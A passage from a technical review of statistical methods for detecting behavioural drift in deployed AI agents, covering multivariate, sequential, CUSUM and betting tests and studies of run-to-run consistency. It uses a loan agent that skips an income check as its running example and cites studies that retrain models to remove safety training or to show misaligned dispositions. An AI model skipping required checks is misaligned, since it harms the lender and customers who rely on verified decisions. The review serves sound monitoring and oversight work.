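Most published tests of this kind compare the text that models write rather than the steps that agents take. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) used this approach to check whether a provider is serving the model it advertises. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that collects short replies to a fixed set of prompts, converts them to vectors and compares them by energy distance. It shuffles replies only within each prompt, so that differences between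 prompts aren't mistaken for a change in the model. When the researchers swapped the model for another, or changed its version, serving software or numerical precision, the monitor detected the change in the next round. It took 18 rounds of 800 requests each to detect a small cut in temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found much lower power with a related distance. When providers had reduced the numerical precision of smaller models, the power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the rate expected for an unchanged model. The same study found large distances between copies of one model running on different serving software. The engineer's test may therefore detect a real difference that the update did not cause.

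### Hotelling's T-squared test

Hotelling's T-squared test compares the average behavioural fingerprints of the two versions:

T² = [n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)] × (x̄₁ − x̄₂)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x̄₁ − x̄₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs, x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the average fingerprints, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies between runs and how the numbers vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, S⁻¹, gives less weight to differences that ordinary variation often produces. For a fingerprint of d numbers, the result is significant if T² exceeds

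d(n₁ + n₂ − 2) / (n₁ + n₂ − d − 1) × F

where F is the 5% critical value of the F distribution with d and n₁ + n₂ − d − 1 degrees of freedom, which statistical software supplies.

For example, a team might record the number of steps and tokens in 30 runs of each version. Longer runs use more tokens, so the two measurements might have a correlation of 0.8. The threshold for T² is then about 6.4. If both averages rise by half a standard deviation after an update, T² is only 4.2, because steps and tokens often rise together anyway. If steps rise by half a standard deviation and tokens fall by the same amount, T² is 37.5. Two separate tests would miss this change, since neither shift is significant on its own.

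Hotelling's T² test assumes that runs are independent, that fingerprints roughly follow a normal distribution and that both versions have the same covariance matrix. Agent data can violate all three assumptions. Retry counts, for instance, aren't normally distributed, because most are zero and a few are large. An engineer can handle non-normal data by keeping T² as the measure of distance and finding the p-value from random splits of the pooled runs instead of the F distribution.

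Tool shares always add up to 100%, so the last one follows from the others and the matrix has no inverse. The engineer has to drop one share or, as in Bhardwaj's version, combine the numbers into a few components that preserve at least 95% of the variation. This may discard a rare but important step because it varies so little. Adding measurements also raises the threshold. With 20 runs per version, it rises from about 4.1 for a single number to about 45 for a fingerprint of 14, so a missing check becomes harder to detect if the other 13 numbers haven't changed.

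T² also compares only averages. If an update makes half of the runs much longer and the other half much shorter, the average length may stay the same. A test based on energy distance can detect that kind of change.

### Repeated runs on the same input

Suppose the 200 new runs come from 20 loan applications with ten runs each. If the agent nearly always skips the check for the same few applications, such as those with a payroll record, the second to tenth runs on each add little information. For m runs per input, with a correlation of ρ between runs on the same input, the sample is worth roughly

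n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent runs. With ρ at 0.3, the 200 runs are worth about 54. An engineer who enters all 200 in Fisher's test will get p-values that are far too small.

When several test questions belong together, treating them as independent can make the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an average) too small. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on tests of language models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 when he allowed for the shared passages. On another test the correction changed it by only 10%, so the size of the problem has to be measured for each set of inputs.

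One solution is to resample whole inputs. The engineer draws 20 applications at random from the 20, allowing repeats, keeps all ten runs of each, and recalculates the difference in skip rates. After 10,000 draws, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true difference. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) used this method on fifteen tasks with five attempts each. Its intervals were typically about 1.5 times as wide as those that treated the attempts as independent. With so few tasks, even these wider intervals are approximate. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) also resamples tasks, because all attempts at a task share its goal, tools and environment.

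New inputs are therefore usually more useful than extra repetitions. In one of Miller's examples, answering each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average by a third, and answering four times cuts it by half. Further repetitions can never cut the variance by more than two thirds in total, because the questions themselves differ in difficulty. Doubling the number of questions always halves the variance.

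Running both versions on the same inputs also makes a change easier to detect, because a paired test removes the differences between inputs. Suppose each version handles the same 40 applications once. Both skip the check on the same 10, and the new version also skips it on 6 others. A one-sided Fisher's test comparing 10 skips out of 40 with 16 out of 40 gives a p-value of about 0.12. McNemar's test uses only the six applications that the two versions treated differently. If the update made no difference, either version was equally likely to be the one that skipped the check on each of these, so the probability that the new version skipped it on all six is 1 in 64, or about 0.016.

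With several runs per input, the engineer can compare the number of skips on each input instead. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does this with counts of successful runs, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the per-task differences by size and compares the ranks of the increases with those of the decreases. Another option is a permutation test that randomly swaps the labels "old" and "new" within each pair, as in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026). With only five pairs, however, there are just 32 possible arrangements, so a one-sided p-value can't go below 0.031 no matter how large the change is.

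### Testing many signals at once

An engineer who is unsure what an update might affect will want to test many signals. If 20 independent signals each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Holm's correction brings the chance of at least one false alarm back to at most 5%. The engineer sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. Suppose five signals have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.024, 0.20 and 0.60. The limits for the first three are 0.010, 0.0125 and 0.0167, so the first two signals count as changed and the third does not. If the third is the income check, its p-value of 0.024 would have been significant had it been the only test. Holm's method also works when signals are related, which matters because step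 counts, token counts and tool shares tend to move together.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can greatly reduce statistical power. With 20 signals, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0025, so a check would have to be skipped in eight of 20 new runs, instead of five, to count as a change. The chance of detecting a rise in the skip rate from 0 to 25% then falls from 58.5% to about 10%. It seems better to name a few critical steps before the comparison, correct only for those, and use the other signals to suggest hypotheses to test on new runs.

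Combining the signals into one score avoids the correction but, as with the Agent Stability Index, can hide a change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) retrained models on subtly harmful advice and tested them for seven kinds of misaligned behaviour. In a preliminary run, two of the seven shifted clearly, but the overall score did not move. Because he had picked those two after seeing the results, he wrote new questions for them and reported only the new answers.

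The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Holm's. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported changes, for example to 5%, instead of the chance of any false alarm. The engineer compares the k-th smallest of the m p-values with 0.05 × k/m, finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, and counts that signal and every signal with a smaller p-value as changed. In the example with five signals, the third limit is 0.03, so the income check would count as changed. The procedure suits a broad search in which someone will follow up each finding. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers both methods and applies them to every comparison, so that users can't correct only for the ones they choose to report.

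Differences that someone found by reading the traces need a test on separate data, because no correction for multiple comparisons covers them. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) splits the prompts into two sets, uses a language model to propose differences from the first, and tests each proposal on the second with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

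### Looking again as runs come in

Suppose an engineer compares 20 runs per version, gets a p-value of 0.09, adds ten more runs and tests again. Each extra test raises the probability that at least one p-value will fall below 0.05 by chance. That threshold limits the false-positive rate to 5% only for a single test on a sample whose size was fixed in advance.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms. The experiments monitored an AI judge, a language model that grades other systems' outputs, as it repeatedly rescored answers that humans had already graded. After every new score, a standard test at the 5% significance level compared the judge's recent scores with its earlier ones, about 240 times per stream of scores. On two datasets, the test raised a false alarm in 75% and 67% of the streams in which nothing had changed. An agent monitor that retests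 a rolling window after every run would have the same problem.

The statistician Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test allows the engineer to look after every run. The engineer states two hypotheses, such as a skip rate of 2% (no change) and one of 25% (a change). After each run, the software adds the logarithm of how much more probable the result is under the second hypothesis than under the first:

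- a skip adds ln(0.25/0.02) = 2.53
- a completed check adds ln(0.75/0.98) = −0.27

For a 5% false-alarm rate and a 10% missed-change rate, testing stops with an alarm when the total reaches ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89, and with "no change" when it falls to ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25. Nine completed checks in a row are enough for "no change". Two skipped checks are enough for an alarm if there are no more than eight completed checks.

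Among tests with the same error rates, Wald's sequential test needs the fewest runs on average when one of the two hypotheses is true. By his formula, telling a 90% success rate from an 80% one takes about 54 runs on average, whether or not the agent has changed, compared with about 101 for a fixed sample. Both figures assume that the old rate is known exactly. Comparing two samples takes 214 runs per version because the old rate must be estimated too.

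### Monitoring for a change at an unknown time

Wald's test ends with a decision, but a deployed agent may work well for months and then change. If the software simply kept adding, 500 good runs would push the total to about −134, and the agent would have to skip the check more than 50 times to bring it back above zero. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), which is about radio signals, describes the usual remedy, a method called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"). Whenever the total becomes negative, the software resets it to zero:

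Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

where xₜ is the amount that run t adds. The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold h.

With the same skip rates and a threshold of 7, S stays at or near zero most of the time while the skip rate is 2%, because the agent rarely skips twice within a few runs. If the rate rises to 25%, the next ten runs might be skip, three checks, skip, two checks, skip, check, skip. After the first skip, S is 2.53. The three checks lower it to 1.72, and the next skip raises it to 4.25. Two more checks and a skip bring it to 6.24, and the last check and skip bring it to 8.50, which is above the threshold and sets off the alarm.

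On average, a run at the new rate adds 0.25 × 2.53 − 0.75 × 0.27, or about 0.43, so reaching the alarm threshold of 7 takes roughly 7/0.43, or 16, runs. According to *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a threshold of h guarantees an average of at least eʰ observations before a false alarm if the observations are independent and the assumed rates are right. For h = 7, that is about 1,100 runs.

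Even when the average wait for a false alarm is 1,100 runs, up to roughly 9% of unchanged agents could set off the alarm within their first 100 runs, because waiting times vary widely. If an operator watched 20 independent signals in this way, false alarms could come as often as every 55 runs on average.

### Small and slow shifts

The expected delay depends on how much the behaviour has changed. In the next table, the threshold stays at 7 and the old skip rate at 2%, while the amounts added are chosen to suit the skip rate the engineer wants to detect.

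| New skip rate | Average added per run | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.43 | 16 runs |
| 10% | 0.084 | 83 runs |
| 5% | 0.016 | 430 runs |

A single run gives little evidence of whether the skip rate is 2% or 5%, since the agent completes the check in at least 95% of runs in both cases. A slow shift is hard to catch because the skip rate stays this low for a long time. A CUSUM designed for a sudden jump can miss the shift altogether. If the amounts it adds and subtracts are set to detect a 25% skip rate, completed checks subtract more from S on average than skips add until the skip rate passes about 9.6%, so S keeps returning to zero below that rate.

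If the software keeps updating its baseline with recent runs, a slow shift can become part of the baseline, even with CUSUM. A fixed baseline avoids this but triggers alarms about legitimate changes. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) show both problems in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*.

### Setting the threshold

The guarantee of 1,100 runs depends on the assumed skip rate of 2%. If the engineer estimated that rate from 4 skips in 200 baseline runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 5%, and at 5% false alarms would be much more frequent. The formula also assumes runs are independent. If the tax office's server fails for an afternoon, several runs in a row may lack the check, and three skips among five runs are enough to trigger an alarm. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that such dependence is normal for deployed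 systems because users adapt to earlier answers and tools create feedback loops.

Thresholds may not transfer between systems. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed monitoring rules on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. The CUSUM rule detected 6 of 18 changed conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler threshold rule detected 11 and 16, respectively, but raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 unchanged conversations.

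*KAISEN* (2026), a tool for checking medical risk models, had a similar problem across groups of simulated patients. At one threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one of three groups, while nearly all the missed changes came from another. The paper recommends no default threshold. It advises operators to decide in advance how often they can accept a false alarm, then calibrate the threshold on data from their own deployment. For the loan agent, this would mean replaying a long stretch of unchanged runs and raising h until false alarms are rare enough.

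### Tests based on betting

Newer methods treat monitoring as a game in which someone bets against the claim that nothing has changed. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes one for comparing two versions of a model. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes it on each new observation. The rules ensure that, if nothing has changed, no strategy can increase the wealth on average. The test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the chosen limit on the probability of a false alarm. For a 5% limit, the threshold is 20. Ville's inequality guarantees that, if nothing has changed, the probability of ever reaching this threshold is at most 5%, no matter how often someone looks or when they stop.

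In the skipped-check example, each skip multiplies the wealth by 0.25/0.02 = 12.5, and each completed check multiplies it by 0.75/0.98 = 0.765. If the true skip rate is 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 12.5 + 0.98 × 0.765 = 1, so the game is fair. If the rate is 25%, the average is about 3.7 and the wealth tends to grow. Wald's test adds the logarithms of these multipliers, so it is already a kind of bet.

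In the newer methods, the bettor can learn what to bet on. In Richter and colleagues' test, a small neural network is trained on the earlier batches and bets on the differences it finds, so nobody has to guess the new rate. The operator can also set a tolerance so that small changes don't count. The researchers tried the test on models they had retrained to remove safety training, using toxicity scores of the models' replies. It detected even the least altered models almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples, with a false alarm rate below 5%. An agent run costs far more than a short reply, so a test that needs hundreds of samples may be too expensive for agents unless the change is large.

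A single long bet can also lose so much wealth while the agent behaves normally that it is slow to detect a later change, a problem CUSUM avoids by resetting. After 100 completed checks in a row, the wealth in the example above would be about two trillionths, and it would take many skips to recover. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) solves this by starting a new bet at every observation and adding up the wealth of all the bets. This changes the guarantee. An alarm threshold of 1/α now means an average of at least 1/α observations before a false alarm, so a threshold of 20 could allow one every 20 runs on average. An operator who wants an average of at least 1,000 runs before a false alarm has to set the threshold to 1,000. The method also needs a set of baseline observations for comparison. In the paper's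 experiments, as few as 30 kept false alarms under control, although the mathematical guarantee becomes exact only as that set grows very large.

In Li's comparison, a betting test gave false alarms in 3% of the unchanged streams from the first dataset and detected 97% of the changes. A method related to CUSUM, carefully calibrated on unchanged data, also kept false alarms low, at 8%, but it detected the subtlest change, a new version of the judge that scored slightly more generously, in only 8% of streams. The betting test needed about 100 scores to detect that change and about 24 to detect a large artificial one. Li designed the betting test and ran both methods on grades instead of agent steps, so its advantage may not be as large on execution traces.

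Betting tests can also monitor a single run. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses one to decide after each step whether an agent's run is heading for a wrong answer, based on scores from a separate checking model. This can stop a failing run early, but it does not compare versions of an agent. If an updated agent reaches right answers without checking anything, the test will probably not raise an alarm.

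### When a test finds no change

The comparison at the start of this section, with no skips in 10 runs and then 3 in 10, was not significant. The agent may still have changed, because a test with 10 runs per version detects a rise in the skip rate from 0 to 25% only 22% of the time. Even if the agent completes the check in all of 20 new runs, the true skip rate could be as high as 14% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

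An observed difference of zero does not rule out a real difference. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* includes a rerun of an unchanged agent on the same tasks three days later. The success rate was the same to two decimal places, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from −7 to +7 percentage points.

To show that behaviour is stable, the engineer has to decide in advance how large a change is acceptable, then collect enough runs to rule out a larger one. Statisticians call this equivalence testing. If the lender accepts a skip rate of up to 5%, it needs 59 runs without a skip. Kaplan fixes such bounds in advance and, when he finds no change, reports how large a change he could have missed. He also compares two samples from the same unchanged model to check that the method doesn't report a difference where there is none. Bhardwaj's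 framework has a third verdict, "inconclusive", for comparisons that find no significant difference but had too little power to detect one.

With enough runs, even a rise in the skip rate from 2.0% to 2.1% becomes statistically significant, although it may not matter. Bhardwaj therefore counts a change as a regression only if it is statistically significant and exceeds a minimum size. For the loan agent, that minimum must be based on how many unverified applications the lender can accept.

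## Experiments that repeat an unchanged agent

The more an agent varies when nothing has changed, the more runs an engineer needs to detect a real change. Several research groups measured this variation in 2026 by giving the same agent the same task many times. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, used 200 questions from HotpotQA, a test in which each answer depends on facts from two passages. The agent could search ten passages by keyword, open one, or submit an answer. Mehta ran the agent ten times per question with each of four models, 8,000 runs in total.

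| Model | Different action sequences per 10 runs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 81.5% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 79.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 73.7% |

Even a very simple agent, with runs averaging only four to five steps, took several routes on the same question at temperature 0.7. When Mehta repeated 20 of the questions five times at temperature 0, Claude and Gemini each followed a single sequence per question, but GPT-5 still averaged 1.4 sequences per question and Llama averaged 2.3.

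Gemini's figure depended on whether the request specified a second sampling setting. The first runs left it out, so the service did not fully apply the temperature, and more than 99% of those runs were identical even at 0.7. If a provider fixed a problem like this between an operator's baseline and the next set of runs, the agent would vary much more.

Mehta also ran each of the four models five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software, for a total of 1,000 runs. Variability here, measured as the standard deviation of the number of steps as a percentage of the mean, was 18% for Claude, 30% for GPT-5, 47% for Gemini and 69% for Llama, the same order as on HotpotQA. Two unrelated rankings of four models would match one time in 24, so this is modest evidence that variability depends partly on the model.

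The more an agent varies between runs, the more runs an engineer needs to detect a change. Suppose an update makes an agent take 10% more steps on the same tasks. To detect this with 90% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, an engineer would need about 54 runs per version if the agent varied as much as Claude did, and about 810 if it varied as much as Llama did.

A count of different sequences also depends on the number of runs. If the loan agent takes one route in 90% of runs and another in 10%, both routes appear in 41% of sets of five runs and in 65% of sets of ten. If an engineer compared ten baseline runs per application with five new ones, the agent would seem more consistent even though nothing had changed. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by also reporting the share of pairs of runs that differ. For the loan agent, that share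 averages 18% regardless of the number of runs.

### Where runs diverge

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three openly available models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times on every task. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical passes.

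They then looked for the first token at which two runs of the same task differed, and typically found it within the first 1% of the trace. For one agent, the median position was the 5th token at its usual temperature and the 56th at temperature 0. In one case, two runs at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a fault in Django, a web framework. In one run, the agent then searched a single file and later inserted the new code in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

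Most differences in wording have no such consequences, so it is more useful for monitoring to know where the actions first differ. In Mehta's experiment, Llama's runs had taken different actions by the second step on half of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. With every model, questions that took more steps also produced more distinct action sequences. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks in business software, shows a similar pattern, with the most variation on tasks that span several applications.

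Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, studied an agent that Adobe had already deployed to answer questions about its products. They ran 739 questions ten times each and compared every pair of runs on the same question. In about a quarter of the pairs, the two answers were not equivalent. The researchers attributed each of these 8,092 pairs to the first step at which the runs acted differently:

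| First difference | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Searches (number, type or content) | 43.9% |
| Reasoning | 17.0% |
| Extra steps in one run | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Only the final text | 18.0% |
| Other | 3.0% |

The number of searches the agent started in parallel in its first round alone accounted for 20.1% of the pairs. The exact shares depend on the threshold for counting two searches as different, and Gupta and colleagues did not try other thresholds. Still, someone monitoring this agent would expect the number of first-round searches to vary a lot even without drift. Gupta and colleagues suggest that designers could set such planning decisions in advance, but they have not tested whether this helps.

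Limits in the harness can also add variation. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent that tests the screens and menus of cars. Its developers ran six test scenarios five times each, and 25 of the 30 runs agreed with the most common result for their scenario. The others mostly ended in an error because the agent ran out of retries or steps. When the agent reached a verdict, it was the same every time. Counting the errors as changed verdicts would therefore overstate how much the agent's verdicts vary.

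### The mix of tools, their order and their arguments

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define two measures of how similar an agent's traces are when it repeats a task. Distributional consistency, Cᵈ, compares the shares of each type of action. Sequential consistency, Cˢ, compares their order:

Cᵈ = 1 − 2/[T·K(K − 1)] × Σ JSD(p, q)

Cˢ = 1 − 2/[T·K(K − 1)] × Σ L(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|)

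T is the number of tasks and K the number of runs per task. The sums cover every pair of runs on the same task. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two runs' action shares p and q, L is the edit distance between their action sequences a and b, and vertical bars denote sequence length. Both scores are 1 when all runs match. If the loan agent takes the same four steps in two runs but verifies income before its recommendation in one and after it in the other, Cᵈ is 1 and Cˢ is 0.5.

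Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 GAIA tasks, which involve web browsing and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers repeated each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. The agents chose similar actions each time but carried them out in a different order, so distributional consistency was substantially higher than sequential consistency. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when".

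Under these formulas, Cᵈ can never be lower than Cˢ, because two traces whose action shares differ must differ at least as much in normalised edit distance. Only the size of the gap, not its direction, is therefore evidence about agents. Less predictably, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that this is because larger models can solve a task in more ways.

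Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, goes one level further down, to the arguments of each call. The study covers 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and sending an email, with ten simulated tools that always return the same result for the same request. Six models attempted every task ten times at temperature 1.0, which gave 1,140 traces. Yagubyan's structural consistency is the same calculation as Cˢ for a single task, applied to tool names. Argument consistency compares the calls that two runs make at the same step:

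argument consistency = (name-value pairs in both calls) / (name-value pairs in either call)

The study averages this score over all pairs of runs and all steps that both runs reach. Suppose two runs verify the baker's income with the same tax number, but one asks for 2025 and the other for 2024. Between them, the two calls contain three distinct name-value pairs and share one, so the score for that step is 1/3.

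Structural consistency averaged 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69. On four deliberately vague tasks, such as "What should I focus on this week?", they averaged 0.79 and 0.52. The final replies almost never matched word for word, even when the agent had called the same tools in the same order.

The gap between 0.87 and 0.69 probably overstates how much the arguments vary. If one run starts with an extra call and then makes exactly the same four calls as another run, structural consistency is 0.8, but argument consistency can fall to zero because the extra call shifts the others and the method compares each one with a different call. Yagubyan acknowledges this problem. The measure also counts "Alice" and "alice" as different values, although the search tool may treat them alike.

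If the order of tools varies less than their arguments, an engineer can detect a change in the order with fewer runs. Suppose the loan agent uses its usual tool order in 90% of baseline runs and its usual arguments in 60%. The formula in the previous section gives about 214 runs per version to detect a fall from 90% to 80%, and about 420 to detect a fall from 60% to 50%. But an average over all arguments could hide a change in one important field, so fields such as the tax year still need their own test.

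Yagubyan also proposes a lightweight monitor that compares only the first two tool calls with a reference trace, since 60% of first differences occurred there. But the tasks needed only about two or three calls on average, so the first two calls made up most of the trace. In a longer process, this monitor would not detect that the agent had skipped a check just before its final decision.

### Differences that matter

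Variation in arguments may be benign in a search query, but it is not benign in general, as Bellibatlu and colleagues show with agents that place medical orders. Yagubyan calls it benign because argument consistency did not predict whether the agent succeeded. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 50 tasks five times each in MedAgentBench, a simulated health-record system, with two small models at two temperatures.

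The less consistent combination was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at temperature 0.7. It placed at least one order in 43 of the 50 tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed between the five runs. In 28 tasks the differences included a medical code, a recorded value, a dose or the substance to be tested. In 26 tasks the agent placed an order in some runs and none in others.

The outcome score often did not reflect these differences. In 22 of the 43 tasks, the benchmark gave all five runs the same failing grade although their orders differed. A hospital that monitored only the grade would not notice if the agent switched from one kind of wrong order to another, possibly more dangerous one. Both models were far smaller than the leading ones and ran at reduced numerical precision, so the rates probably don't apply to better agents.

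### Consistency and correctness

Mehta compared questions on which the agent used at most two different action sequences in ten runs with questions on which it used four or more. With every model, the agent was more accurate on the questions where it used fewer sequences.

| Model | Accuracy, at most 2 sequences | Accuracy, 4 or more sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% |
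| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% |

Hard questions could explain much of this, since they may lead an agent both to try more routes and to fail more often. Mehta adjusted for difficulty, measured by how often all four models answered a question correctly. The correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy stayed fairly strong for Gemini (−0.49), was weak for GPT-5 and Llama (−0.16 each) and disappeared for Claude (0.01). The adjustment is imperfect because each model's own answers count towards the difficulty score. The SWE-bench runs can't settle this, since Mehta has success rates for only 10 of those 50 tasks.

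An agent can also be consistently wrong. Mehta sorted the 36 hardest questions by model and found 61 cases in which an agent kept to one or two sequences. In 52 of them, its most common answer was marked wrong. About 30% of those answers were right but worded differently from the official answer, but most were real errors.

Agreement between runs is still useful for deciding which answers to trust. When Mehta accepted an answer only if three runs agreed on it, accuracy for three of the models rose from 74–82% on single runs to 87–88%, but 38–46% of the questions went unanswered. With Gemini, accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. This filter compares final answers, so it would accept a matching answer from three runs that all skipped the same check.

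Yagubyan reports a similar link between consistent tool order and correctness. Model-task combinations with structural consistency of at least 0.90 reached 90% correctness, compared with 61% for the rest. Some of this link comes from how Yagubyan defined success, because the grading rules required the agent to call certain tools. A run that left one out usually lowered the consistency score and also failed the task.

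Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, went beyond measuring consistency and trained models to be more consistent. Their measure starts two runs from the same point in a conversation and compares the meaning of their actions:

U = E[Σ γᵗ · d(aₜ, a′ₜ)]

Here aₜ and a′ₜ are the two runs' actions at step t, and E is the average over many pairs of runs. A language model sets d to 0 if the actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. The factor γ is below 1, so later differences count for less. Unlike edit distance, this measure does not count harmless rewording as a difference.

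The researchers trained a small network to predict U and then rewarded models for keeping U low. On ToolSandbox, a test of tool use, the measured divergence of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 0.67 to 0.32. On an airline benchmark, the divergence did not improve (0.873 before training and 0.875 after).

An agent can become more consistent while performing worse, as happened on one airline task. After training, the agent failed more often, and its average completion of the task fell from 37.5% to 12.5%. Its results also varied less, with the standard deviation falling from 0.52 to 0.35. But the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, doubled from 1.4 to 2.8 because the mean fell by a larger proportion. An engineer who tracked only this ratio would conclude that the agent had become less consistent. Tracking the mean and standard deviation separately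 avoids this mistake.

### Are varied paths a fault?

Researchers disagree about whether an agent should take the same path every time. Rabanser and colleagues include path consistency in their reliability score because varied sequences make an agent harder to audit and can change how it fails. They accept that an agent with several approaches may cope better with unexpected obstacles, and they let users leave path consistency out of the score, for example when evaluating a brainstorming tool, where variety is part of the purpose.

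Bjarnason and colleagues found evidence that variation between runs can help. One of their coding agents solved 31% of tasks at temperature 1.0 but only 20% at temperature 0, though temperature made no significant difference for another agent. Variation also makes retries worthwhile. In a different harness, the first agent solved 34% of tasks on a single attempt and 53% at least once in five attempts. But it solved only 15.5% on all five, so an operator who can't tell which attempts succeeded gains little from retrying.

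*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* tests the effect of removing the variation more directly. It measures the share of desktop computer tasks that each agent completed in all three attempts. Switching off random sampling raised this share from 12.5% to 18% for one model and from 15% to 20.5% for another, but lowered it from 22% to 17% for a third. Switching it off and also giving the agents a fixed plan did not reliably improve on ordinary random sampling.

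Rewriting the tasks to spell out what counted as success worked better, raising the share for all three of the stronger models tested, for example from 45% to 58% with GPT-5. The researchers then gave the agents plans drawn from earlier attempts, which helped GPT-5 and Kimi but lowered Claude's share from 67% to 63%. They still regard unstable strategies as a cause of failure and recommend strategies that hold up across runs, but on this evidence, simply forcing an agent to repeat itself is not a dependable way to improve it.

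### Variation at one time and drift over time

These experiments measure how much an agent's behaviour varies between runs at roughly one time. They don't show whether it shifts over months, because the researchers treat all runs of an agent as a single sample. The term "baseline behavioural drift" in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) can obscure this, because it refers to run-to-run differences between replies to the same prompt. At temperature 0, the number of different replies from GPT-4o mini was 24% of the number of runs, which describes the spread an operator should expect between runs.

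Runs from a single day may also understate normal variation. Suppose the loan agent skips the income check in 5% of runs when the tax office's server is fast and in 20% when it is slow. If an engineer collects 100 baseline runs on a fast day and 100 new runs on a slow one, we would expect about 5 skips in the baseline and 20 in the new runs. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.001 for those counts, although neither the model nor the harness has changed. Spreading the baseline runs over several weeks would reveal this variation, which repeating them on the same fast day would not, provided the engineer treats runs from the same day as a group, as with repeated runs on the same input.

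Benchmarks deliberately remove much of this variation. Yagubyan's simulated tools, for example, never time out or change their replies. When the computer-use researchers made cosmetic changes to the desktop, the share of tasks that Claude completed in all three attempts fell from 61% to 56%. A deployed agent constantly encounters such changes, so its normal variation may be larger than that measured in benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues call for tests to be repeated at regular intervals as tools and data change. The three-day rerun described in the previous section is a small step in that direction, but it is too short to reveal a slow shift.

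## Experiments in which the agent was deliberately changed

Researchers can test how often a monitor catches real changes by altering the agent themselves, for example by replacing its model, and checking whether the monitor raises an alarm. Running an unchanged agent many times shows only how often the monitor would raise a false alarm.

Experiments that deliberately change an agent also need to include unaltered agents, because a monitor that always raised an alarm would catch every change. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a test of this kind with 637 pairs of agent episodes, each made up of an episode with an inserted fault, such as a fabricated claim, and a clean version of the same episode. A checking program's score is the share of faulty episodes it flags minus the share of clean ones it flags, so a program that flags everything scores zero. A program that flags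 90% of faulty episodes and 40% of clean ones gets the same score as one that flags 50% of faulty episodes and no clean ones, so an operator would want to see both shares.

### The AgentAssay fingerprint

In March 2026, Bhardwaj reported that comparing behavioural fingerprints had 86% power to detect changes in agents, while pass/fail testing had none. The experiment doesn't support this comparison, because nobody had changed the agents.

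AgentAssay, the framework behind the claim, turns each trace into a fingerprint of 14 numbers, which fall into six groups:

| Group | What it records |
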